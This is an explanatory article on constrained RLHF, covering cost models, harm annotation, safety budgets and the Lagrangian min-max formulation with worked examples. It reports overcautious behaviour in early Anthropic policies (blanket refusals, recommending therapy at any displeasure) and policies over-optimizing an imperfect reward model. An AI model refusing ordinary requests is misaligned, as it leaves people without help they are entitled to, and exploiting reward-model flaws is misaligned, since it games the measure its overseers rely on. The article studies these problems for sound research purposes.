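# Constrained Min-Max Training for Safety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

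## What constrained RLHF is and why it was proposed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Constrained RLHF is a version of it that makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping its average measured harm at or below a limit the developers choose in advance. To hold the limit, training penalizes harm, strengthening the penalty while the model is over the limit and weakening it while the model is under. One update changes the model to maximize the penalized score and another changes the penalty's strength to minimize it, which gives the problem its min-max form. The idea was familiar in control engineering by the 1990s and reached language models in October 2023.

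### The RLHF pipeline

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which doesn't always answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, answers in two sentences and stops.

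Lambert divides the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune the base model on example questions and answers so that it replies in the right form. Then they collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. Last, they train the language model to score well on that reward model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from the first step serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and the later training keeps the policy close to it.

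To collect comparisons, developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the reason for asking in this way: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as politeness or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to write. The Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l is

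P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of word predictions, and training adjusts it until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

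The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward of zero has no particular meaning. The scores can be used to rank responses, but not to determine whether any of them is acceptable. A safety limit needs a fixed threshold for what is acceptable, so constrained RLHF usually adds a cost model trained on safe-or-unsafe labels as well as comparisons.

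Policy training would be simple if the reward model were right about everything. It is an approximation, and a policy under training drifts toward whatever the approximation overrates. Researchers at Anthropic measured this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparison data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained policies against one of the two and scored the policies with the other. The scores agreed early in training and then parted, with the held-out model giving the lower marks. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of the reference policy:

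maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the weight of the penalty. How much the penalty matters varies considerably. The Anthropic runs used a weight of 0.001, and the researchers suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether, whereas Lambert considers regularisation necessary because the reward is always a proxy.

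Several algorithms can optimise the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them and updates the policy in small, clipped steps. To reduce noise, it uses a value function that estimates the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the value function by sampling several responses to the same prompt and rating each against the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a value function nor a separate reward model. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the reward equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the preference comparisons can train the policy directly.

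### Why one score is not enough

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other answers with remarks on planning, patience and state of mind. The answer is more helpful because it does what the user asked and is better structured, but the refusal is less harmful. An annotator who can give only one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness on the spot. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice, and the next annotator may weigh the two differently. In the paper's data, annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, so the gain on safety was not large.

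A poor balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in training shows in the finished model's behaviour. Many of Anthropic's early policies responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The Anthropic researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A flat refusal earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, since the model only has to recognise a risky request. The data made this worse because annotators had marked the *more harmful* of two responses, which teaches a model what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. The researchers then trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, in effect reweighting the two aims by hand, though they considered this only a partial fix.

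The same conflict appears in reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, using a public set of Anthropic's comparisons. They trained some models on only the helpfulness data, some on only the harmlessness data, and some on both. On XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, the harmlessness-only models ranked responses correctly for 98.67% of the items that should be refused and 5.76% of the items that should be answered. Mixing the data did not reliably combine both strengths. The mixed models got right about 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the safety items that at least one model trained on a single kind of data got right.

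That measure puts the mixed models at a disadvantage, since two specialists with opposite tendencies will between them get nearly every item right, and results from models this small may not hold for large ones. Still, the result supports scoring helpfulness and harm with separate models, though it doesn't show how to combine the two scores.

### A fixed weight or a budget

The simplest way to balance reward against cost is to use a fixed weight, which some papers call reward shaping. Training maximises reward minus the weight times cost. With a weight of 2, a response whose cost is one point higher scores better overall only if its reward is more than two points higher. Developers choose the weight before training and find out afterwards how much harm the policy produces. If they are unhappy with the result, they change the weight and train again. Dai and colleagues ran seven weights between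 0.01 and 100 for their comparison. A good weight also doesn't carry over to the next project, because reward and cost scores have no common unit. If a new reward model's scores are more spread out, the same weight has a different effect.

Developers set a limit on average harm, and training finds how much weight to give harm relative to helpfulness. While average harm exceeds the limit, the weight on harm rises and training favors safer responses more strongly. Once average harm drops below the limit, the weight falls and helpfulness counts for more. This decrease is much of the case for the method. A policy already within the limit gains little from more refusals, so training does less to encourage the blanket caution that Anthropic saw.

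A budget and a fixed weight are less different than they sound. Developers still have to choose the budget, and unless the cost is simply the rate of harmful responses, a budget of −1 on a cost model's scale is no easier to interpret than a weight of 2. In well-behaved cases, the weight that training settles on would have worked equally well as a fixed weight, had developers known it in advance. The budget saves them from searching for that weight and gives them a target they can check. It limits the average cost, so individual responses can still exceed it.

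### From constrained decision processes to language models

Budgets of this kind are older than RLHF. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold. A policy is feasible if each expected total cost is at or below its threshold, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Dai and colleagues cite Eitan Altman for this formulation, as does *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which dates it to 1999. A typical engineering problem is a network controller that must maximise throughput while keeping delay under a limit.

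In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) devised learning algorithms for a stricter variant, in which the limit applies to the high-cost tail of outcomes rather than their average. Their agent minimises a main cost plus a multiplier times the excess over the limit. Updates move the policy in the direction that lowers this sum and the multiplier in the direction that raises it. They proved that the procedure converges to a locally optimal policy and tested it on an optimal stopping problem and on advertisement recommendation.

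Standard RLHF for language models, as Lambert explains, takes each prompt from a dataset, treats the whole response as one action and has no further state. The total cost over time is therefore a single cost score per response.

Two papers brought constraints into RLHF in October 2023. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) addressed overoptimization rather than harm. It combined several reward models, each a useful guide only up to a certain score, beyond which higher scores go with worse human ratings. Constraints kept each score within its useful range, and the multipliers acted as weights learned during training. The other paper, the preprint of *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023), constrained a cost model's average score. Dai and colleagues describe their method as the first integration of safe reinforcement learning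 with RLHF. That is fair for limits on harm, but Moskovitz and colleagues have at least an equal claim to the general use of constraints in RLHF. Later methods use other kinds of limits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### The sign convention

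Papers differ in their signs, and a formula carried from one to another can reverse the meaning of the limit. Throughout, a higher cost c means a worse response, and the average cost must be at most the budget d:

maximise E[r] − β · KL, subject to E[c] ≤ d.

A multiplier λ ≥ 0, the price of harm, joins the objective and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d) − β · KL.

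Training maximises L over the policy and minimises it over λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the limit in the same form but leaves the KL term out of its Lagrangian. Dai and colleagues write the constraint as E[c] + d ≤ 0, so their d is the negative of the budget above, and a larger d means a stricter safety requirement. They also negate the objective, so they minimise over the policy and maximise over λ. Other papers, including *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), set minimum scores instead of maximum costs. Treating the negative of the score as a cost converts one to the other, so a score of at least b becomes a cost of at most −b.

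### Three meanings of a stable safety boundary

A "safety boundary" may be the cost model's zero threshold, which separates safe responses from unsafe ones, or the budget, which limits the average cost across responses. Claims that training keeps the boundary "stable" usually refer to the budget, and "stable" can mean three things.

Convergence can mean that training settles, so that the multiplier λ and the average cost stop changing. This may not happen, because the policy and λ react to each other and may cycle. λ rises, the policy becomes safer, λ falls, and the policy becomes less safe again. Theorists often prove convergence only for the average of all the policies produced during training, which nobody deploys. Researchers are therefore interested in the last iterate, the final policy that training produces. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment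 via Optimistic Primal-Dual* studies this case.

It can also mean that the final policy is within budget. A run may settle above the budget, for instance because the developers capped λ too low for the penalty to bring the cost down. A run that is still oscillating may happen to stop when the cost is under d. The training curve is weak evidence of whether the final policy is within budget. *Safe RLHF* updates the multiplier using a moving average of recent cost scores, which includes scores for responses from earlier versions of the policy. Measuring the cost on fresh samples from the finished model is more reliable.

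It can also mean that the limit holds on new prompts. The expectation E[c] is taken over the training prompts, but users of a deployed model will send others. A policy can stay within the limit on mostly innocent questions and far exceed it when some users try to extract harmful answers. From the second round of training onward, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model and also trained it on the prompts that exposed weaknesses. This widens the range of prompts the limit covers, but testing whether it holds on new prompts still requires prompts left out of training and a judge of harm other than the cost model used to train the policy.

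## Defining the safety limit and training a cost model

Before reinforcement learning starts, developers must decide what counts as harm, train a cost model c to measure it, and choose a budget d that limits the policy's average cost. A policy that stays under this budget is safe only if the cost model measures harm accurately and d is low enough.

### Labelling and ranking responses

In *Safe RLHF*, workers annotate responses in two stages. They first read a prompt with one response and check the two together against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and controversial politics. They label the response safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then compare responses to the same prompt and rank them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each prompt has three to six responses, which gives 3 to 15 pairs.

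The scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a companion dataset with safety labels for 333,963 prompt-response pairs. Workers judge each response together with its prompt, so a harmful question can still have a safe answer. If a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model replies that theft is illegal, the exchange counts as safe, though a filter that looks for dangerous topics might flag it. The rules also require every safe response to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness, so the labels and rankings can't contradict each other.

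Separate rankings not only raised agreement between workers but also brought their judgements closer to those of the researchers, who inspected a tenth of each batch. The researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements they checked and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. Ranking harm is still hard, and people are evidently much better at judging whether a response is acceptable than which of two is worse. Workers on *BeaverTails* agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels but only 60.91% of the harmlessness rankings, where coin flips would agree about half the time.

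Separate rankings may produce better policies, but this is less certain. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, trained three Llama-based models on separate rankings and on combined ones, and compared each result with its starting model. Separate rankings gave harmlessness win rates of 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5%, against 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8% for combined rankings. But the runs with separate rankings used Safe RLHF and those with combined rankings used ordinary RLHF, so the difference can't be attributed to the annotation alone.

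A safe-or-unsafe label also puts a mild insult in the same class as help with a massacre. *PKU-SafeRLHF* therefore adds three grades of severity:

- Minor harm has short-lived effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professionals or the government to step in.
- Severe harm does widespread, lasting damage to groups and needs a national or international response.

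A moderation model trained on these labels distinguished safe from unsafe with 93% accuracy and assigned the correct grade 85% of the time. It was less accurate on severe cases, where mistakes matter most, and graded only 64% of them as severe.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same three grades to models that accept images. The grades were meant to reduce inconsistency among annotators, who had looked at different parts of an image and reached different verdicts. The paper also defined a seven-point safety scale, on which harmful responses score from −3 to −1, a bare refusal scores 0, and responses that explain the danger or guide the user elsewhere score higher. If the sign is reversed to make the score a cost, a bare refusal has a higher cost than one that explains or redirects, which gives the policy some incentive to do more than refuse.

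### The cost model's loss

Like a reward model, a cost model gives each response a single score. For each pair of responses, let y_h be the one that workers ranked as more harmful and y_l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Dai and colleagues train the cost model to minimise

L_C = −E[log σ(c(x, y_h) − c(x, y_l))] − E[log σ(s_h · c(x, y_h)) + log σ(s_l · c(x, y_l))].

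The first expectation is the comparison term, which is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss applied to harm instead of quality. It shrinks as the more harmful response scores further above the other. The second is the classification term, which shrinks as the scores of unsafe responses rise above zero and those of safe responses fall below it.

Only the labels keep all the costs from shifting by the same amount. Suppose an unsafe response has cost 2 and a safe one has cost −1. The comparison term contributes 0.05 to the loss and the two labels contribute 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If both costs rise by 4, the gap is still 3, so the comparison term doesn't change, but the safe response now has cost 3 and its label alone contributes 3.05.

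Dai and colleagues explain the zero point with an imagined response y_0, which lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has cost zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people find y more harmful than y_0 is σ(c(x, y) − 0) = σ(c(x, y)). An unsafe label therefore acts as an additional comparison in which y was judged more harmful than y_0, and a safe label as one in which y_0 was judged more harmful. A response with cost 2 has an 88% chance of being judged more harmful than a borderline one, and a response with cost −3 has a 5% chance.

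To see what the safety labels add, the researchers trained a cost model on the first round's comparisons alone. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. Each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so the model can add the same amount to all of a prompt's scores without changing the training loss. A safe response to one prompt may therefore score higher than a harmful response to another.

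Winning a comparison is also poor evidence of safety, because *PKU-SafeRLHF* marks the safer of two responses even when both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran 43,452 of the dataset's pairs through a GPT-4o-mini filter, which flagged 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe. This is a problem for *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which appears to train its cost model on comparisons alone and then counts every score above zero as harmful. The method is meant to keep the policy within its limit with high probability, but training on comparisons alone does not make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

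*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that labels are too weak even when the loss includes them, because k responses to a prompt have k labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons. Five responses, for example, have 5 labels and 10 comparisons. These counts are right for distinct judgements, but the loss above includes both labels every time a pair appears, so it has 20 label terms and 10 comparison terms. The two kinds of term also don't have to conflict, since a model can rank two safe responses and still keep both below zero. The paper's examples are more persuasive than this counting argument. A Safe RLHF cost model scored harmless responses as unsafe, apparently because they contained words such as "lock picking" or "dangerous", while a cost model built to judge meaning scored the same responses as safe.

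### How accurate cost models are

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, each with fresh data and a new cost model.

| Cost model | Pairs ranked correctly | Safe/unsafe labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, comparisons only | 69.5% | 55.4% |
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| All rounds together | 70.44% | 85.83% |

A ranking accuracy near 75% is reasonable, given that workers agreed with each other on about two thirds of harmlessness judgements. The fall in label accuracy after the first round is more worrying, and probably happened because the data became harder. The prompts now included the researchers' attacks, and the responses came from a policy that had already learned to avoid obvious harm. The data therefore included subtler cases, such as a refusal that goes on to discuss murder weapons.

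The mix of responses also changed, which makes the later accuracy figures less impressive than they seem. In the first round, 44% of pairs contained two unsafe responses and 41% two safe ones. By the third, 83% contained two safe responses, and nearly 89% of the paired responses were safe. On test data with that mix, a model that labeled every response safe would be more accurate than the third cost model, which scored 85.88%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a cost model once a policy is mostly safe, and developers need to know separately how many harmful responses the model misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

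*Safe RLHF-V* measured how much data a cost model needs. With 5,000 pairs, its cost model ranked 54.5% of pairs correctly, hardly better than chance, while a reward model trained on the same amount of data reached 82.2%. The cost model reached 76.6% at 10,000 pairs and 79.3% at 15,000, then levelled off at 80.4% by 30,000. Its accuracy on safe-or-unsafe labels rose from 66.1% to 87.8% between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs and gained two more points after that. Ji and colleagues attribute the slow start to the complexity of safety constraints, but there is only one figure per data size, so a bad training run at 5,000 pairs could explain part of it. Their loss multiplies the classification term by a constant k, which lets developers set how much the labels count relative to the rankings.

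Although people agree more on labels than on rankings, a plain safety classifier worked less well as the cost than the full cost model. When Dai and colleagues used a classifier's logits (the raw scores that it converts to probabilities) as the cost, the policy's harmlessness improved much less, though they show this result only in a plot. *BeaverTails* gives numbers for a related test with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category. Prompted GPT-4 compared the trained policies with the original Alpaca-7B. The full cost model gave a harmlessness win rate of 82.57%, against 64.50% when the cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities and 59.07% when it was their mean. Helpfulness win rates were also lower, at 74.00% with the highest probability and 69.43% with the mean, against 85.57% with the full cost model.

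A classifier only has to separate harmful responses from harmless ones, so it may give a bad response and a terrible one almost the same probability of harm. A policy then gains little by moving from terrible to bad. Rankings help because they show which response is worse. Averaging the classifier's probabilities across categories adds to the problem, because a response that is extremely harmful in one category and harmless in the other thirteen gets a low average. Some of the gap between the classifier and rankings may instead come from scale, since a probability never falls below zero and the budget has to be set accordingly.

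### Disagreement about harm

More data won't remove every error, because people disagree about what the right label is. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models relabel the *BeaverTails* responses about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. The researchers estimate that a new team of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the 30,000-response version of the dataset. They are extrapolating from models to people, but their estimate is consistent with the original workers' 81.68% agreement rate.

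They also studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated, and traced the disagreement to three causes. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the model had replied safely. The instructions were also unclear about whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a harmful remark. Finally, some raters held different values. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the model replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest, Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters tended to accept it. Better training for raters can fix the first problem, and clearer rules can fix the second. When raters disagree because of their values, there is no correct label to recover, and a cost model trained on majority votes enforces the majority's view.

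Safety labels also depend on the list of harm categories. *CourtGuard* (2026) found that some *BeaverTails* labels flip under other definitions of harm, partly because the dataset includes broad classes such as controversial topics and non-violent unethical behaviour. Disagreement is also concentrated near the boundary between safe and harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people who rated prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong reached a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Automated judges do no better, with a kappa of 0.56 across the safety measures in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026). One of its judges, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, but more about chemical weapons. Two developers who set the same budget but use different judges would therefore enforce different limits.

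Label errors affect the finished policy. *CleanRM* (2026) trained reward models on *PKU-SafeRLHF* data, with and without correcting for noisy labels, and used them to train two policies. All the correction methods it tested raised safety scores. For the policy based on Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three benchmark scores was 0.287 without correction, and the paper's own method improved it by 79.5%. These runs had no budget or multiplier, but a cost model trained on the same kind of data would learn the same kinds of errors.

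### Three ways to set the budget

Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a cost of at most zero for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The lower limit leaves a safety margin below zero, but how much harm it permits depends on how widely the costs vary.

Suppose two policies produce responses whose costs are normally distributed with mean −3, so both meet the budget exactly. If the standard deviation is 3 for the first policy and 6 for the second, about 16% of the first policy's responses and 31% of the second's have costs above zero. To bring that share down to 1%, the first policy would need an average cost of about −7 and the second about −14.

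Real costs may not be normally distributed. The Safe RLHF cost model sorts responses into two clusters, and if nine responses in ten had cost −5 and the tenth had cost 15, the average would still be −3. The budget also isn't a fixed standard over time, because each round had a new cost model. A score of −3 in the third round may not correspond to the same behaviour as −3 in the second.

*A margin over the reference policy.* Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the trained policy to be safer than the reference policy by a chosen amount m. Written as a cost, the limit is

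E_π[c] ≤ E_ref[c] − m.

Requiring the policy's average cost to be at least m below the reference policy's is the same as setting an absolute budget of d = E_ref[c] − m. Developers can estimate the reference policy's average once, because that policy is frozen. If the cost model mistakenly adds f(x) to the cost of every response to prompt x, both averages rise by E[f(x)] and the difference between them stays the same. A margin is therefore the better choice for a cost model trained only on comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary.

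The drawback is that a model safer than the reference may still be unsafe. If the reference model's average cost is 4, a margin of 3 still allows an average of 1, which is on the harmful side of the line. About half the responses of Alpaca-7B, the starting model in *Safe RLHF*, were harmful, so a modest improvement would still leave many harmful responses.

The easiest safety limit to explain is a rate of harmful responses. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the average cost is the share of harmful responses, and a budget of 0.05 allows at most 5% of responses to be harmful. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a limit of this kind for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The log-probability of the safe answer may drop by more than 0.1 from its value at the start of training on at most 5% of the safety examples.

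They prove that a limit on the average drop can leave many examples over the threshold, but this result is milder than it sounds. If a quantity is never negative and its average is at most μ, then at most a share μ/τ of examples can exceed a threshold τ. For example, an average of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5 allow up to 10%. The costs in *Safe RLHF* can be negative, so this bound doesn't apply to them, and a few extremely safe responses can offset any number of harmful ones.

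Counting violations doesn't suit gradient training because the count jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never lower than it. With the settings in their main experiments, the ramp is ten times the drop when the answer has become less likely and zero otherwise, so training limits the average drop to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This is still a limit on an average, but gains on easy examples can no longer offset losses on hard ones. Constrained RLHF could do the same by averaging max(c, 0) instead of c.

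Reinforcement learning can use the count directly, since it only needs a score for each sampled response. But the count penalizes a slightly harmful response as much as a catastrophic one, which is a stronger form of the classifier's weakness. It is also sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses are harmful and the scorer gets 15% of safe and unsafe responses wrong, about the overall error rate of the later Safe RLHF cost models. The scorer will flag 16.4% of responses, about 90% of them harmless. The policy would appear far over a 5% budget, and training would push it to avoid anything that looks alarming. Calibrating the scorer's average level can reduce this error. Developers can also train on the graded cost and use people's labels to choose d, lowering it until reviewers find an acceptable share of harmful responses in fresh samples.

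## How a safety limit becomes a min-max problem

Even with a cost model and a budget, developers can't train on the limit directly, because each gradient update only raises or lowers a single score. The Lagrangian combines the reward and the limit into one score.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only two possible responses. The harmful one has reward 1 and cost +1, and the safe one has reward 0 and cost −1. The reference policy gives each response half the time, β is 0.5 and the budget is −0.6. If the trained policy gives the harmful response with probability p, its average cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p can be at most 20% within the budget.

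### Why minimising over λ enforces the budget

The Lagrangian, as before, is

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

With the policy fixed, we look for the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes L. A policy with p = 50% matches the reference, so its KL penalty is zero. Its average reward is 0.5 and its average cost is 0, which is 0.6 over budget, so L = 0.5 − 0.6λ. L is −5.5 at λ = 10 and −59.5 at λ = 100, and it falls without bound as λ grows.

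A policy with p = 10% is 0.2 under budget, and its Lagrangian is −0.08 + 0.2λ, where the first term is negative because the KL penalty is larger than the reward. Any positive λ raises the value, so the minimum is at λ = 0. At p = 20% the policy is exactly at budget, and λ doesn't change the value.

Minimising over λ therefore leaves a policy with its ordinary KL-penalised reward if it keeps to the budget, and with minus infinity if it doesn't. The policy that maximises this result must be within budget, so

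max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

is the constrained problem in another form. Huang and colleagues write constrained RLHF this way, as do Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives the same argument for constrained Markov decision processes in general.

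Without the condition λ ≥ 0, minimisation would penalise a policy for staying under the budget as heavily as for exceeding it, so a policy safer than the budget would have to become more harmful. Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for omitting this condition from its update.

Training usually does the two operations in the opposite order, finding a good policy for the current λ and then adjusting λ. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), a method for reinforcement learning in general, minimises over λ on the outside and maximises over the policy on the inside, raising λ until the policy satisfies the constraint. In some problems, swapping the order changes the answer. We can check whether this happens in RLHF by solving the inner problem exactly.

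### The best policy for a given λ

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the policy has to maximise E[r − λc] − β · KL. This is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward. The solution is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses to x, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take logarithms, which gives r − λc = β · log(π_λ/π_ref) + β · log Z_λ. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

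E_x[β · log Z_λ(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π_λ is the unique best policy.

In the example, the odds of the harmful response against the safe one are exp((1 − 2λ)/0.5), or exp(2 − 4λ). Without the constraint, λ is 0 and the odds are 7.39 to 1, so the policy gives the harmful response 88% of the time. The budget requires odds of 1 to 4. Solving 2 − 4λ = ln(1/4) gives the optimal value, λ* ≈ 0.85.

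Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), the reward and cost terms can also be applied one after the other. Wachi and colleagues write the constrained optimum as the policy that reward training alone would produce, reweighted by exp(−λ*c/β). In the example, reward training gives odds of 7.39, and the safety step multiplies them by 0.034 to give 0.25, or 1 to 4.

The formula implies that the order of the two steps doesn't matter, and Wachi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B. Training for helpfulness and then safety gave broadly the same results as the reverse. The results differed most visibly when they trained for safety first with β/λ at 0.01, the smallest value they used. They suspect the differences arose because the model couldn't represent the ideal policy or because optimisation fell short of it, neither of which the formula accounts for.

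### The dual function and its slope

Putting π_λ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function:

D(λ) = λd + β · E_x[log Z_λ(x)].

For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ. D(λ) is the height of the highest of these lines at each λ, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines never curves downward. D is therefore convex, and any minimum that training finds is the true one. The slope of D at λ is the slope of the highest line there, which belongs to π_λ:

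D′(λ) = d − E[c], with the average cost taken under π_λ.

This is the slack in the budget, so minimising D means raising λ while the best policy is over budget and lowering λ while it is under budget.

| λ | Harmful share | Average cost | Slack (slope of D) | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 | −1.36 | 0.717 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.200 |
| 0.85 | 20% | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 12% | −0.76 | 0.16 | 0.117 |
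| 1.5 | 2% | −0.96 | 0.36 | 0.263 |

Setting λ too high is also a mistake. At λ = 1.5, the policy almost never gives the harmful response, but it loses more reward than the budget requires.

Huang and colleagues also derive how strongly the policy reacts to λ from the curvature of D, which is the variance of the cost among the policy's responses to a single prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Raising λ can only shift probability between responses that differ in cost, so it has no effect on a prompt if the cost model scores every response to it the same. Huang and colleagues estimated D from an Alpaca-7B model's responses to 1,000 prompts, and the curve had a clear single minimum, as the theory predicts.

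λ* measures approximately how much the best achievable value of reward minus KL penalty rises per unit of relaxation in the safety budget. Relaxing the budget in the example from −0.6 to −0.5 raises this value from 0.104 to 0.185. The gain of 0.081 is close to 0.085, the product of λ* and the change in the budget.

### Slater's condition and strong duality

For a policy within budget, the Lagrangian equals the penalised reward plus λ times the slack, and that product can't be negative. D(λ) is at least as large as the Lagrangian, so every λ gives an upper bound on the penalised reward of any policy within budget. In the example, the lowest of these bounds is 0.104, at λ*. The policy with p = 20% has a reward of 0.2 and a KL penalty of 0.096, so its penalised reward is also 0.104. The lowest bound therefore equals the best achievable value, which is called strong duality, and the order of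 minimising and maximising makes no difference. If the two values differed, the difference would be called a duality gap.

Slater's condition is the usual guarantee of strong duality. It requires at least one policy whose average cost is strictly below d. This is enough for constrained RLHF as long as the policy can be any probability distribution, because the average reward and cost are linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty is convex in them. The optimal policy and multiplier then form a saddle point:

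L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ), for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0.

With λ at 0.85, every change to the policy lowers L. With p at 20%, no change to λ can lower it any further.

Wachi and colleagues consider Slater's condition easy to satisfy in practice, since a policy can always refuse anything that might be unsafe. That is plausible, but whether refusing is enough depends on how the cost model scores refusals. On the seven-point scale in *Safe RLHF-V*, a bare refusal scores 0, so a policy that only refused would exceed any budget below zero.

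A strictly feasible policy also gives an upper bound on λ*. The bound is the difference in penalised reward between the optimal policy and the feasible one, divided by the feasible policy's slack. The optimal policy has a penalised reward of 0.104, and the policy with p = 10% has a penalised reward of −0.084 and a slack of 0.2, so λ* is at most (0.104 + 0.084)/0.2 = 0.94. When the safest policies have little slack, the bound is loose and λ* may be very large.

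If no policy meets the budget, there is no λ*. Costs in the example can't go below −1, so with a budget of −1.2, even a policy that always gives the safe response is 0.2 over. D then falls without bound as λ grows. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, describe the multiplier of an infeasible problem as infinite. In a training run, λ would keep rising, reward would count for less and less relative to cost, and the policy would eventually minimise harm scores with no regard for helpfulness.

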